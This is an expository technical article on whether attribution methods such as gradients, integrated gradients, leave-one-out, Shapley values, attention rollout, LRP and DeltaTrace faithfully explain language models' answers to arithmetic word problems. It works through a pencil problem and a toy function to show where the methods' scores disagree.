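# Faithfulness and reliability of attribution methods for explaining mathematical reasoning in language models

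## What attribution scores are and what it means for them to be faithful

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input an attribution score, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. For a language model, the parts are words, numbers or sentences in the text it received. People usually view the scores as a heat map, with high-scoring words shaded darker. The map can explain how the model reached its answer only if the scores are *faithful*, meaning that they match what the output actually depends on.

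Arithmetic word problems suit the study of faithfulness because anyone can write down the correct solution in advance. This one will serve throughout:

> Maya has 3 boxes with 4 pencils each. Her brother is 9 years old. She gives away 5 pencils. How many pencils are left?

The answer is 3 × 4 − 5 = 7. The brother's age is a *distractor*, a sentence that the solution does not need.

### How a language model produces the answer

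Software first splits the problem into tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and digits. From these the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, the computation runs through a stack of layers and ends in a list of numbers $h$, the hidden state, which summarizes the text so far. Each vocabulary token $y$ has its own list of weights $W_y$, and its logit is the product $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

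$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

Suppose the logits after "The answer is" are 9 for "7", 7 for "12" and 6 for "17", and every other token has negligible probability. The probabilities of these three tokens are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The system picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model gives high probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of text. This objective doesn't require the model to reach "7" by multiplying and subtracting.

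If a user asks for the answer alone, the model has to produce "7" in one pass through its layers. It can instead write "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 7". Researchers call such steps a chain of thought, and this report calls them *written working*. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the 12 is already in the input when the model does the subtraction. Written working once made a large difference to accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), solved only about 15% of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K collection, and that models kept struggling with it until chain-of-thought methods arrived.

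When a model writes out its working, the intermediate steps can be explained as well as the final answer. The final "7" may depend mostly on the "12" just before it, and the "12" on the 3 and the 4 in the problem. A heat map for the "7" could then give the 3 and the 4 low scores even though the whole solution depends on them. So anyone who presents a heat map has to name its *target*, the output that the scores explain.

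### One heat map, three readings

An attribution method assigns a single number to each input feature. In language tasks, the features are usually word fragments or combinations of them (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*). A simple way to compute the number is to replace one unit of text with a neutral input, such as a blank, and record how far the logit of the target output ("7" in the pencil problem) falls. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead score the target against a rival output. Comparing "7" with "17" would pick out the parts of the input that favored subtracting the 5 over adding it, and leave out those that only made a number likely at that point.

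Here is an invented map for a model that answers at once, with the token "7" as the target and bold type for high scores:

> Maya has **3** boxes with **4** pencils each. Her brother is 9 years old. She gives away **5** pencils. How many pencils are **left**?

Suppose the score is 0.9 for the 3, 0.8 for the 4 and the 5, 0.6 for "left", and under 0.1 for everything else, including the 9. At least three quite different processes could produce these scores. Most people would find the scores reassuring, because the three numbers used in the solution and a word related to subtraction score high, while the distractor scores low.

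The model may have calculated the answer, multiplying 3 by 4 and subtracting 5 because Maya gave pencils away. It may instead have matched a keyword. "Left" often goes with subtraction in schoolbook problems, and the model may multiply the first two relevant numbers and subtract the last whenever the word appears. Or it may have recalled a similar problem. Its training text probably contained many pencil problems, and the combination of 3, 4, 5 and "left" may be enough to single out one whose answer was 7. All three explanations fit the attribution map because the same four units matter to the output in each.

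Distinguishing the readings requires changing the problem. One option is to change the 3 boxes to 6. Another is to keep the numbers and the word "left" but remove the subtraction: "Maya has 3 boxes with 4 pencils each, and 5 pencils left over from last year. How many pencils does she have?"

| Process behind the answer | Answer with 6 boxes | Answer with 5 pencils "left over" |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 19 | 17 |
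| Keyword match | 19 | 7 |
| Recall of a similar problem | probably still 7 | probably still 7 |

The heat map contains none of this information. A real model could also mix the processes, for instance by multiplying correctly and then choosing between plus and minus based on a single word.

### Faithful, plausible, correct, reliable

Much of the later literature takes its terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. To show the danger of confusing the two, the paper describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The worst outcome may be an explanation that persuades the judge but misdescribes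 the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should not be used to test faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an attribution map is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map. If a map of the pencil problem shades the same words a teacher would, that is evidence only that the map is plausible. Nor does a map's usefulness show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the better-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though every map misrepresents the model.

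Some measurements support distinguishing how faithful a map is from how sensible it looks. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the top-scoring 20% of tokens, deleted or replaced the rest, and checked whether this preserved the model's original prediction better than keeping a random set of the same size. They then compared each map's success on this test with its overlap with the words that human annotators had marked as important. For GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the absolute correlation was below 0.04. This result provides no evidence that sensible-looking maps tend to be faithful, but with about 400 examples per model, the study could easily have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14, and the task involved no arithmetic.

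Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the model answers 16 because it mistakenly added the brother's age: 3 × 4 + 9 − 5. A faithful map would have to give the 9 a high score. This would look wrong to a teacher, but it would accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out using human-provided correct labels to evaluate faithfulness because such labels bias the evaluation toward what the model should have done.

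*Reliability* means getting similar results across runs, models and settings, and attribution methods have a mixed record on it. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) gave a transformer the words "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", after which it predicted "are". They applied three gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word, and each method distributed importance differently over the words. Across a set of newspaper sentences, the simplest method ranked the nouns as grammar would suggest in 55% of cases, and a variant that averages over noisy copies of the input did so in 84%. These models were small by today's standards, but the choice of model still matters in more recent work. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested attribution methods on two versions of Gemma-2b, a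 model with about 2 billion parameters, as it sorted news stories by topic. Erasing each word in turn gave the best or nearly the best scores on the version they had trained for the task, but no method consistently beat a random choice of words on the general instruction-following version.

An attribution method can be reliable without being faithful. One that always shades every digit would be perfectly stable but carry no information about the model. Maps can also disagree for good reason. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can yield contradictory attributions for the same input. The attributions may differ because the models work differently inside. This possibility affects how to interpret older tests, such as Ding and Koehn's, which checked faithfulness partly by comparing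 a model's maps with those of a smaller model they had trained to imitate it. That check assumes that models which behave alike also reason alike, which Jacovi and Goldberg had listed among the assumptions researchers were making, usually without stating it.

### Faithful with respect to what?

Nobody can observe a model's "reasoning process" directly, so every test of faithfulness measures a proxy. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against yes-or-no verdicts, because every explanation loses information by simplifying, and a critic can always find some input on which it fails. They called instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

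Madsen and colleagues offer a definition that makes the conditions explicit. A set of scores is faithful relative to a model, a family of interventions (deliberate changes to the input or to the model's internal values) and a tolerance $\xi$. It has to meet two requirements. *Agreement* means that the scores predict what happens under those interventions:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

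Here $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change in the target's logit predicted from the scores, and $\Delta \ell_y$ is the change measured when the model is run with the intervention. *Validity* means that training prepared the model for the altered inputs, so its response doesn't merely reflect their unfamiliarity.

The pencil problem, with invented figures, shows how agreement works. Suppose the interventions blank out one or more numbers and the tolerance is 0.5. The scores imply that blanking either the 3 or the 4 lowers the logit of "7" by 3.0, and both predictions are right. If the method computed its scores by blanking single numbers, this success is automatic. Blanking both numbers is a more demanding test. Adding the scores predicts a fall of 6.0, but the observed fall is 3.4, because losing either factor already ruins the product and losing the second does little further harm. The error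 of 2.6 exceeds the tolerance, so the scores are faithful for single blanks but not for pairs. Adding the scores assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify and that is a poor one for multiplication.

The validity requirement deserves more suspicion because Madsen and colleagues, who proposed it, work at Guide Labs, which builds models meant to be interpretable from the start and trained its own model, Steerling-8B, on text with masked tokens. Blanking a token is therefore valid for Steerling-8B by design and invalid for most ordinary language models. Still, the requirement addresses a real problem. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replaced high-scoring words in film reviews with a mask symbol, the instruction-following Gemma-2b rated about 95% of the results less probable than 99% of ordinary review sentences. When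 a second language model filled the gaps with fluent text, the figure was between about 1% and 11%, depending on that model and on the attribution method. The problem is easier to avoid in word problems than in most text, since "6 boxes" is as ordinary as "3 boxes". It seems reasonable to count a swap of numbers as valid even for a model that wasn't trained on blanks.

A claim that an attribution map is faithful is incomplete unless it says how the input was changed to test it, because a different change can also reverse the result. In experiments by Basu and Chakraborty, one set of maps for a Llama 3.2 model beat random choices of words 86% of the time when the other words were deleted, but 43% of the time when they were replaced with words from other examples. Switching between deletion and replacement moved 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task across the threshold they had set for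 positive evidence. They tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, inference and news topics, so the rate for arithmetic could be different.

When faithfulness is defined relative to a family of interventions, a faithful map may establish little. If blanking the 3, the 4, the 5 or "left" lowers the logit of "7" by the amounts the scores imply, the map is faithful under those interventions, but the model could still have reached its answer by calculation, keyword matching or recall. This falls short of identifying what Jacovi and Goldberg call the "true reasoning process". To get closer to it, the family has to include changes on which the three processes give different answers, such as the 6 boxes and the leftover pencils.

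### The problem collections

Four collections supply most of the problems in this field:

- **MultiArith** has short problems that take more than one operation, as the pencil problem does.
- **SVAMP** has simple problems whose authors varied the wording and structure of existing ones, to catch models that rely on surface patterns.
- **GSM8K** has about 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps with the four basic operations, according to *ExpHarness* (2026). Its test portion has 1,319 problems, and a cleaned-up version without the ambiguous or flawed ones keeps 1,209, as *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) notes.
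- **MATH** has 12,500 competition problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory, and is much harder than the other three.

Leading models now solve almost all such problems. The top five models listed in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), all from 2025, scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on a 500-problem sample of MATH. Most attribution experiments on arithmetic use much smaller open models, of roughly 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, partly because many methods need access to a model's internals. At either size, a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Models with identical accuracy may solve the same problems in different ways (*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026).

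## Computing scores for the words and numbers in a problem

An attribution score for the 3 in the pencil problem depends on the model, the method, the output being explained, the pieces of text that get scores, and the altered problem used for comparison. Papers often leave the last three unstated. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that scores from a language model have no fixed meaning without them. Nguyen proposes a "contract" with five entries: the quantity to explain (such as a logit or probability), what stays fixed, the output, the process by which the model generates text, and the parts of the input that can receive a score. The contract doesn't include the altered problem, although changing it can flip the sign of a score.

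### The target

The obvious target is the answer token, "7", but the score can be computed for its logit, its probability or its log-probability. Suppose the logits are 9 for "7", 7 for "12" and 6 for "17", as before, and the words "How many" raise all three by 2. Those words score 2 if the target is the logit but about 0 if it is the log-probability, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So words that make numbers in general more likely at that point get credit when the target is the logit, but mostly don't when it is the log-probability.

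Nguyen measured how much the ranking of prompt tokens depends on the output value being explained, using a gradient-based method on OLMoE-1B-7B as it answered 120 short factual questions. The rankings for the logit and the log-probability had a correlation of only 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation between the rankings for log-probability and probability was even lower, at 0.47, although each value is a rescaling of the other.

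A logit difference, like the earlier one between "7" and "17", is a more pointed target. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used the same idea to explain mistakes. Their target is

$$\Delta \ell = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}} = h^\top (W_{\text{wrong}} - W_{\text{right}})$$

where $h$ is again the hidden state and each $W$ a token's list of weights.

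The hard part is finding the two tokens, the wrong one and its replacement. Tan and colleagues looked for the earliest token at which a solution went wrong, and accepted a replacement only if it put the solution back on a correct path. They found such a pair for 41% of 91 failures by Qwen3-0.6B on MATH. The scores left a substantial share of these cases unexplained, whereas a heat map was enough in most cases on instruction-following and coding tasks. In one MATH failure, the model had written that $(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$ and continued with a 0, where the correct digit is 1. A heat map would be of limited help here because both digits depend on the 1.0175 and the 20, and the error lies in what the model did with them. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons for such errors.

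The target can also be a whole response $y$, with its tokens held exactly as the model wrote them:

$$F(x; y) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before token $t$. The score covers the written working as well as the answer, so a word or number can score high because it affected the response, even if it had no part in the calculation. For example, if the model writes "her brother's age, 9, is irrelevant", the 9 in the problem will score high because that sentence would be improbable without it.

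When the target is only the final "7", some of the score also goes to the written working instead of the problem. In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score (ignoring signs) and the question received 25%. A reader could easily conclude from such a map that the question hardly mattered, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. When Nguyen held the generated text fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed. Those answers were at most 16 tokens long. Written working for a math problem is usually much longer, and there are other methods for tracing a number's influence through it.

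### The unit

Models process tokens, but a person reading a word problem wants scores for words and numbers. Some tokenizers split every number into digits, so 48 becomes "4" and "8". A common fix is to add up the scores of the pieces, as *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) does to get scores for whole words.

Adding token scores works well for methods that divide a fixed total among the tokens, but it can mislead when the scores come from deletions. Deleting the "4" from "48 pencils" leaves a problem about 8 pencils, and deleting the "8" leaves one about 4. Both problems still contain a number, so the two effects need not add up to the effect of removing 48. Deleting the whole number at once avoids this.

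Gradient-based methods also require a choice about how to compute a single score for each token. The model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and these methods return a value for every number in the list. Tan and colleagues add the values, which preserves the sign but lets positive and negative values cancel. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) instead takes the length of the list of gradients (the square root of the summed squares), which is never negative. Two maps labeled "gradient" can therefore differ even for the same model, problem and target.

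Tokens that readers don't see, such as the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, also receive part of the score. In Nguyen's measurements on the full input, they received 36%, the system prompt received 10%, and the question and generated text received the rest. Much of the 36% went to the marker at the very start of the text, which tends to absorb attention without carrying content. Tan and colleagues leave such markers out when they scale the colors of a heat map. Including them can make every word of the problem look pale.

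### The comparison input

When people credit something for an outcome, they implicitly imagine the case without it. For this reason, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require an explicit comparison input. They suggest a black image for image models, but text has no equally natural blank. Zhou and Shah delete words, and list as alternatives a token that means "unknown", a mask token, an all-zero embedding, or a word that another model fills in.

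For numbers, the choice determines what the score measures. Deleting the "3" tests whether its presence matters, while changing it to "5" tests whether its value matters. Suppose a model recalls the answer, and its recall depends on there being some number before "boxes" but not on which number. Deleting the 3 would lower the logit of "7", so the 3 would score high. Changing it to 5 would leave "7" as the answer, so the score would be close to zero. A model that calculates would switch to 15 when the problem has 5 boxes, so the 3 would score high under both comparisons.

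The comparison input should also be neutral, which is worth checking. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta et al., 2018) compared real questions about images with empty ones. The model kept about 44% of its original accuracy when it received no question. The paper excluded every case where emptying the question left the top answer unchanged, because scores are not very informative when both inputs lead to the same prediction. The equivalent check for the pencil problem is to blank the numbers and confirm that the model no longer answers "7".

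For the pencil problem, a statement complete enough for someone else to reproduce the scores might read: "We explain the logit of '7' minus the logit of '17' at the first token after 'The answer is', with no written working. Each number gets one score, computed by comparing it with a different number of the same length while all other words stay fixed."

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The methods differ most in how they handle multiplication, and a small function is enough to show it. Let

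$$f(a, b, c, d) = ab - c$$

with $a = 3$ boxes, $b = 4$ pencils per box, $c = 5$ pencils given away and $d = 9$, the brother's age, which the function ignores. The value is 7. The comparison input sets everything to zero, where the value is 0.

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input. For $a$ it is $b = 4$, since one more box would add four pencils. For $b$ it is 3, for $c$ it is −1 and for $d$ it is 0. So the 3 gets a score of 4 and the 4 gets a score of 3, which is right for the effect of a small change but odd as a measure of contribution. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the value of the input:

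$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This gives 12, 12, −5 and 0. The scores add up to 19, although the function's value is 7.

Both methods need little compute. One forward pass computes the output, and one backward pass, as used in training, computes all the slopes at once. Their main weakness is that a slope describes the function only near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero even though it alone produced the output.

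Probabilities flatten in a similar way. The slope of an answer's probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.13 when $p$ is 0.84 but 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. As the probability of "7" approaches 1, its gradients shrink, which is a good reason to use the logit as the target. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, blame this noise for the weak results of gradient × input on Llama 2-7b.

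*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with flat regions by averaging the slope along a straight line from the comparison input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the toy function, $b$ equals $4\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, so the slope for $a$ is $4\alpha$. This slope averages 2, and multiplying that average by the change in $a$, which is 3, gives a score of 6. The slope for $b$ averages 1.5, so its score is 1.5 × 4, which is also 6. The scores for $c$ and $d$ are −5 and 0, so the total is 7, which equals $F(x) - F(x')$. The scores always add up to this difference for functions that are smooth enough, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

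Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each of which needs its own gradient. In a language model, points on the line between the embedding of "3" and a list of zeros don't correspond to any token, so the model didn't process them in training. Completeness can also fail badly in a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As the input moves along the line, the router switches sub-networks, which makes the output jump, and the gradients don't capture these jumps.

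Nguyen tested integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B and found that the sum of the scores typically differed from the true change in the model's output by 56% of that change with 20 integration points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Freezing the router's choices reduced the gap to 17% at 200 points. Anyone using integrated gradients can check for this gap by comparing the sum with the measured change. A ranking can still be useful when the gap is large, since Nguyen's rankings beat random ones on 91% of targets in a deletion test.

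### Deleting and replacing

Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, removes one unit and records the change:

$$\text{LOO}_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Setting $a$ to zero in the toy function takes the result from 7 to −5, so $a$ scores 12, as does $b$. Setting $c$ to zero raises the result to 12, so $c$ scores −5, and $d$ scores 0. If we instead change $a$ from 3 to 5, the result becomes 15 and $a$ scores 7 − 15 = −8. The sign flips because the score now compares the number of pencils from 3 boxes with the number from 5 boxes, rather than from none.

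The method needs no access to the model's internals. It runs the model once on the original problem and once for each unit, so the pencil problem, with 24 words, takes 25 runs. Long inputs take a lot of compute, but most word problems are short.

A bigger worry is that deleting one word at a time can miss the importance of redundant words. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", which remains very positive if any one adjective is removed. In the pencil problem, "gives away" and "left" both suggest subtraction. If either is enough for the model, deleting them one at a time will give both a score near zero, even though the model relies on having at least one of them. The opposite happens with factors in a product, where the 3 and the 4 are each credited with the entire 12.

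Deleting words also produces text unlike anything the model normally sees. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, try to avoid this by having a second language model, RoBERTa, fill the gaps. Their method starts from random scores and repeats three steps. It picks 30% of the tokens at random, replaces them with RoBERTa's predictions, and measures the fall $\Delta p$ in the target's probability. Every replaced token then gains

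$$\ln \frac{1 + \Delta p}{1 - \Delta p}$$

and every other token loses the same amount. If the probability of "7" falls from 0.84 to 0.34, for example, the replaced tokens gain about 1.1. A final softmax turns the totals into positive scores that sum to one. The loop stops once the target is still among the model's top three predictions after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.

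Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on general text, using six GPT and OPT models with about 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The method suits arithmetic less well. When RoBERTa replaces a 3, it may choose 3 again, which changes nothing, or it may choose 6, which makes "7" the wrong answer. The score then mixes the effect of a number's presence with the effect of its value. The stopping rule is also lenient when the target is a digit, since there are only ten digits and the top three may include "7" by luck. Because every score is positive, the scores can't show that a word pushed the model away from "7".

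Noiser, the method of Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, adds random noise to the embeddings of the words. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that doesn't change the prediction. It then takes the smallest of these amounts, applies it to each token in turn, and records how far the target's probability falls. This keeps the altered input close to the original. The result is harder to interpret for numbers, because adding a little noise to the embedding of "3" neither removes the number nor turns it into a different one.

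### Shapley values

Leave-one-out always removes a unit from an otherwise complete problem. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of a unit over every possible context. Start from the comparison input, switch the real units in one at a time, and note how much the output changes when unit $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

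$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S) \right]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ units, $S$ is the set already in place when $i$ is added, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$. In the toy function, $a$ is added before $b$ in half of the orders and contributes nothing, because 3 × 0 is 0. In the other half it contributes 12, so its average is 6. The average for $b$ is also 6, and $c$ always contributes −5.

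These scores match those from integrated gradients, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, comparing both inputs with zero. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because it is the smaller value along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$. Shapley values give each input one half because the output stays at zero until both inputs have been changed from zero to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

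The amount of computation depends heavily on the unit. Using the four numbers as units requires running 16 combinations, but using all 24 words gives almost 17 million, so software has to sample. Achtibat and colleagues computed approximate Shapley values for image models but found that the method took too much computation for large language models. LIME, a related method that takes less computation, runs the model on randomly altered inputs, fits a linear regression to the results, and uses the coefficients as scores. Both methods run the model on many problems with words missing, such as "Maya 3 with each brother 5 left", and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the responses to such inputs could distort the scores.

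### Attention weights

In an attention layer, each position in the text collects information from earlier positions:

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The model computes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the hidden states. $A$ holds the attention weights, which determine how much each position takes from every other, $V$ holds the content it takes, and $d_k$ is a scaling constant. The weights for each position add up to one, so they look like importance scores. Common methods average the weights over all layers, use only the last layer, or multiply the weight matrices of successive layers together (attention rollout). All three take little more computation than an ordinary forward pass.

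Attention weights don't depend on the target, so the map for the pencil problem would be identical whether it was meant to explain "7" or "17". The weights also have no sign, and they leave out most of the network. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that rollout ignores the content in $V$ and the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately after attention. A word can have a large weight and pass on almost nothing. Some methods use gradients to make attention weights specific to a target, and these do better, but plain rollout did worse than random scores on Llama 2-7b in deletion tests by Achtibat and colleagues.

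### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target's logit and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Where a layer adds up weighted inputs, each input takes a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon} \, R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance arriving at output $j$, $z_j$ is that output's value, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The last operation in the toy function is 12 − 5 = 7, so the relevance of 7 splits into 12 for the product and −5 for $c$.

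The method must then divide the 12 between the 3 and the 4. It can't do this in proportion to their contributions, because neither factor contributed anything separately. Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, to give every factor in a product an equal share, so the toy scores are again 6, 6, −5 and 0. They prove that this equal split matches the product's Shapley values when the comparison is zero.

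The rule matters because attention itself multiplies weights by content. An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the content. AttnLRP sends half to each, and the weights' half continues back through the softmax:

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \Big( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \Big)$$

where $s_i$ is the softmax output. Some relevance disappears at this step. Given $N$ zeros, a softmax returns $1/N$ for each, so part of its output doesn't come from any input, and Achtibat and colleagues assign that part to a constant. The token scores therefore need not add up to the logit. Activation functions, which act on one number at a time, simply pass relevance through unchanged. Early versions of LRP for transformers skipped the feed-forward blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer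 Language Models* (2025).

AttnLRP needs about as much computation as a gradient, regardless of input length. Its weakness is that the scores can depend on how the network arranges its arithmetic. You et al. show this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, AttnLRP first splits the 24 equally between the 4 and the pair, then splits the pair's 12 equally, so the 2, 3 and 4 get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes 2 × (3 × 4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6, even though the function and its gradients are the same.

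You and colleagues also compared LRP with leave-one-out, which they treat as the reference. When BERT, a small older model, judged the sentiment of reviews, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out more closely than AttnLRP did. Achtibat and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on Llama 2-7b, in tests that removed progressively more tokens. The dependence on grouping is a real defect, but disagreement with leave-one-out is a weaker objection. Leave-one-out gives each factor of 2 × 3 × 4 a score of 24, and no method that divides 24 among the three factors could match that.

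### DeltaTrace

Gradients and AttnLRP work from a single run of the model. DeltaTrace, from October 2026, uses two. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, run the original prompt and then a copy in which an end-of-text marker replaces every token they want to score. The model's stored response is the same in both runs, and the target is the change in its log-probability:

$$\Delta F = F(x_1; y) - F(x_0; y)$$

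The method then divides $\Delta F$ among the tokens by modifying the backward pass. An ordinary backward pass multiplies tangent slopes, meaning the slope of each operation at the original input. DeltaTrace replaces each one with a secant slope, that of the straight line between the two runs. If an internal value $a$ feeds into $h$, the slope is

$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta a} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

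For the function that is flat beyond $x = 1$, the tangent at $x = 2$ has slope 0, but the secant from 0 to 2 has slope 0.5. Multiplying the secant's slope by the change in $x$ gives the full change of 1 in the function's value. Integrated gradients gives the same answer by averaging gradients over many points, while the secant method uses only the two endpoints.

Products need a rule of their own because both factors change between the runs. The change in $ab$ has three parts:

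$$\Delta(ab) = b_0\,\Delta a + a_0\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b$$

The last part belongs to neither factor alone, and DeltaTrace splits it equally between them. This is the same as multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other factor over the two runs. With zero as the comparison, the average of $b$ is 2 and the average of $a$ is 1.5, so the score for $a$ is 2 × 3 = 6 and the score for $b$ is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The score for $c$ is −5. DeltaTrace handles attention the same way, using average weights and average content.

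The softmax also has a special rule, since raising one probability has to lower the others. Its slopes use the logarithmic mean of each probability in the two runs,

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{\ln p_1 - \ln p_0}$$

which is about 0.43 for a probability that goes from 0.2 to 0.8. The rule then subtracts a weighted average of the incoming slopes, so that the changes in probability cancel out overall.

The backward pass gives each input token a list of slopes $m_i$, one for every entry of its embedding. The token's score is the dot product of these slopes and the change in its embedding, $A_i = \langle m_i, \Delta e_i \rangle$. Because every rule accounts exactly for the change it handles, the scores add up to $\Delta F$. A positive score means that the token supported the response, relative to the masked prompt, and a negative score means that it opposed the response. Adding the scores of the tokens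 in a sentence, such as the brother's sentence in the pencil problem, gives a score for that sentence. The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Liang and colleagues report that it took 11.4 seconds for 16 examples on Qwen3-8B.

The scores sum exactly to the effect of masking all the scored tokens together, but splitting the shared part equally is a convention, so a token's score can differ from the effect of masking that token alone. In the toy function, the 3 gets a score of 6, but masking only the 3 lowers the output by 12. The masked prompt is also very strange text, so part of $\Delta F$ may reflect the model's response to a long row of end markers.

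These scores also depend on how the factors are grouped. With zero as the comparison, applying the product rule to (2 × 3) × 4 gives the factors 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12, as LRP does, but regrouping the factors changes the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that methods that chain slopes over finite steps have this problem, while ordinary derivatives don't.

### Why the scores disagree

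| Method | $a = 3$ | $b = 4$ | $c = 5$ | $d = 9$ | Sum | Cost on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 6 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient × input | 12 | 12 | −5 | 0 | 19 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Leave-one-out | 12 | 12 | −5 | 0 | 19 | one forward pass per unit, plus one |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 6 | −5 | 0 | 7 | 20 to 300 gradients |
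| Shapley values | 6 | 6 | −5 | 0 | 7 | up to $2^n$ forward passes for $n$ units |
| AttnLRP | 6 | 6 | −5 | 0 | 7 | about one forward and one backward pass |
| DeltaTrace | 6 | 6 | −5 | 0 | 7 | two forward passes and one backward pass |

Apart from the plain gradient, which measures something else, the methods disagree only about the product. If the function were $a + b - c$, they would all return 3, 4 and −5. With $ab - c$, gradient × input and leave-one-out count the 12 once for each factor, so their total exceeds 7 by exactly 12. The other methods count it once and divide it between the factors. Both approaches are defensible. Counting the 12 twice makes sense because Maya would have 12 fewer pencils if there were no boxes, and also if the boxes were empty. Counting it once makes sense because the boxes held only 12 pencils in total.

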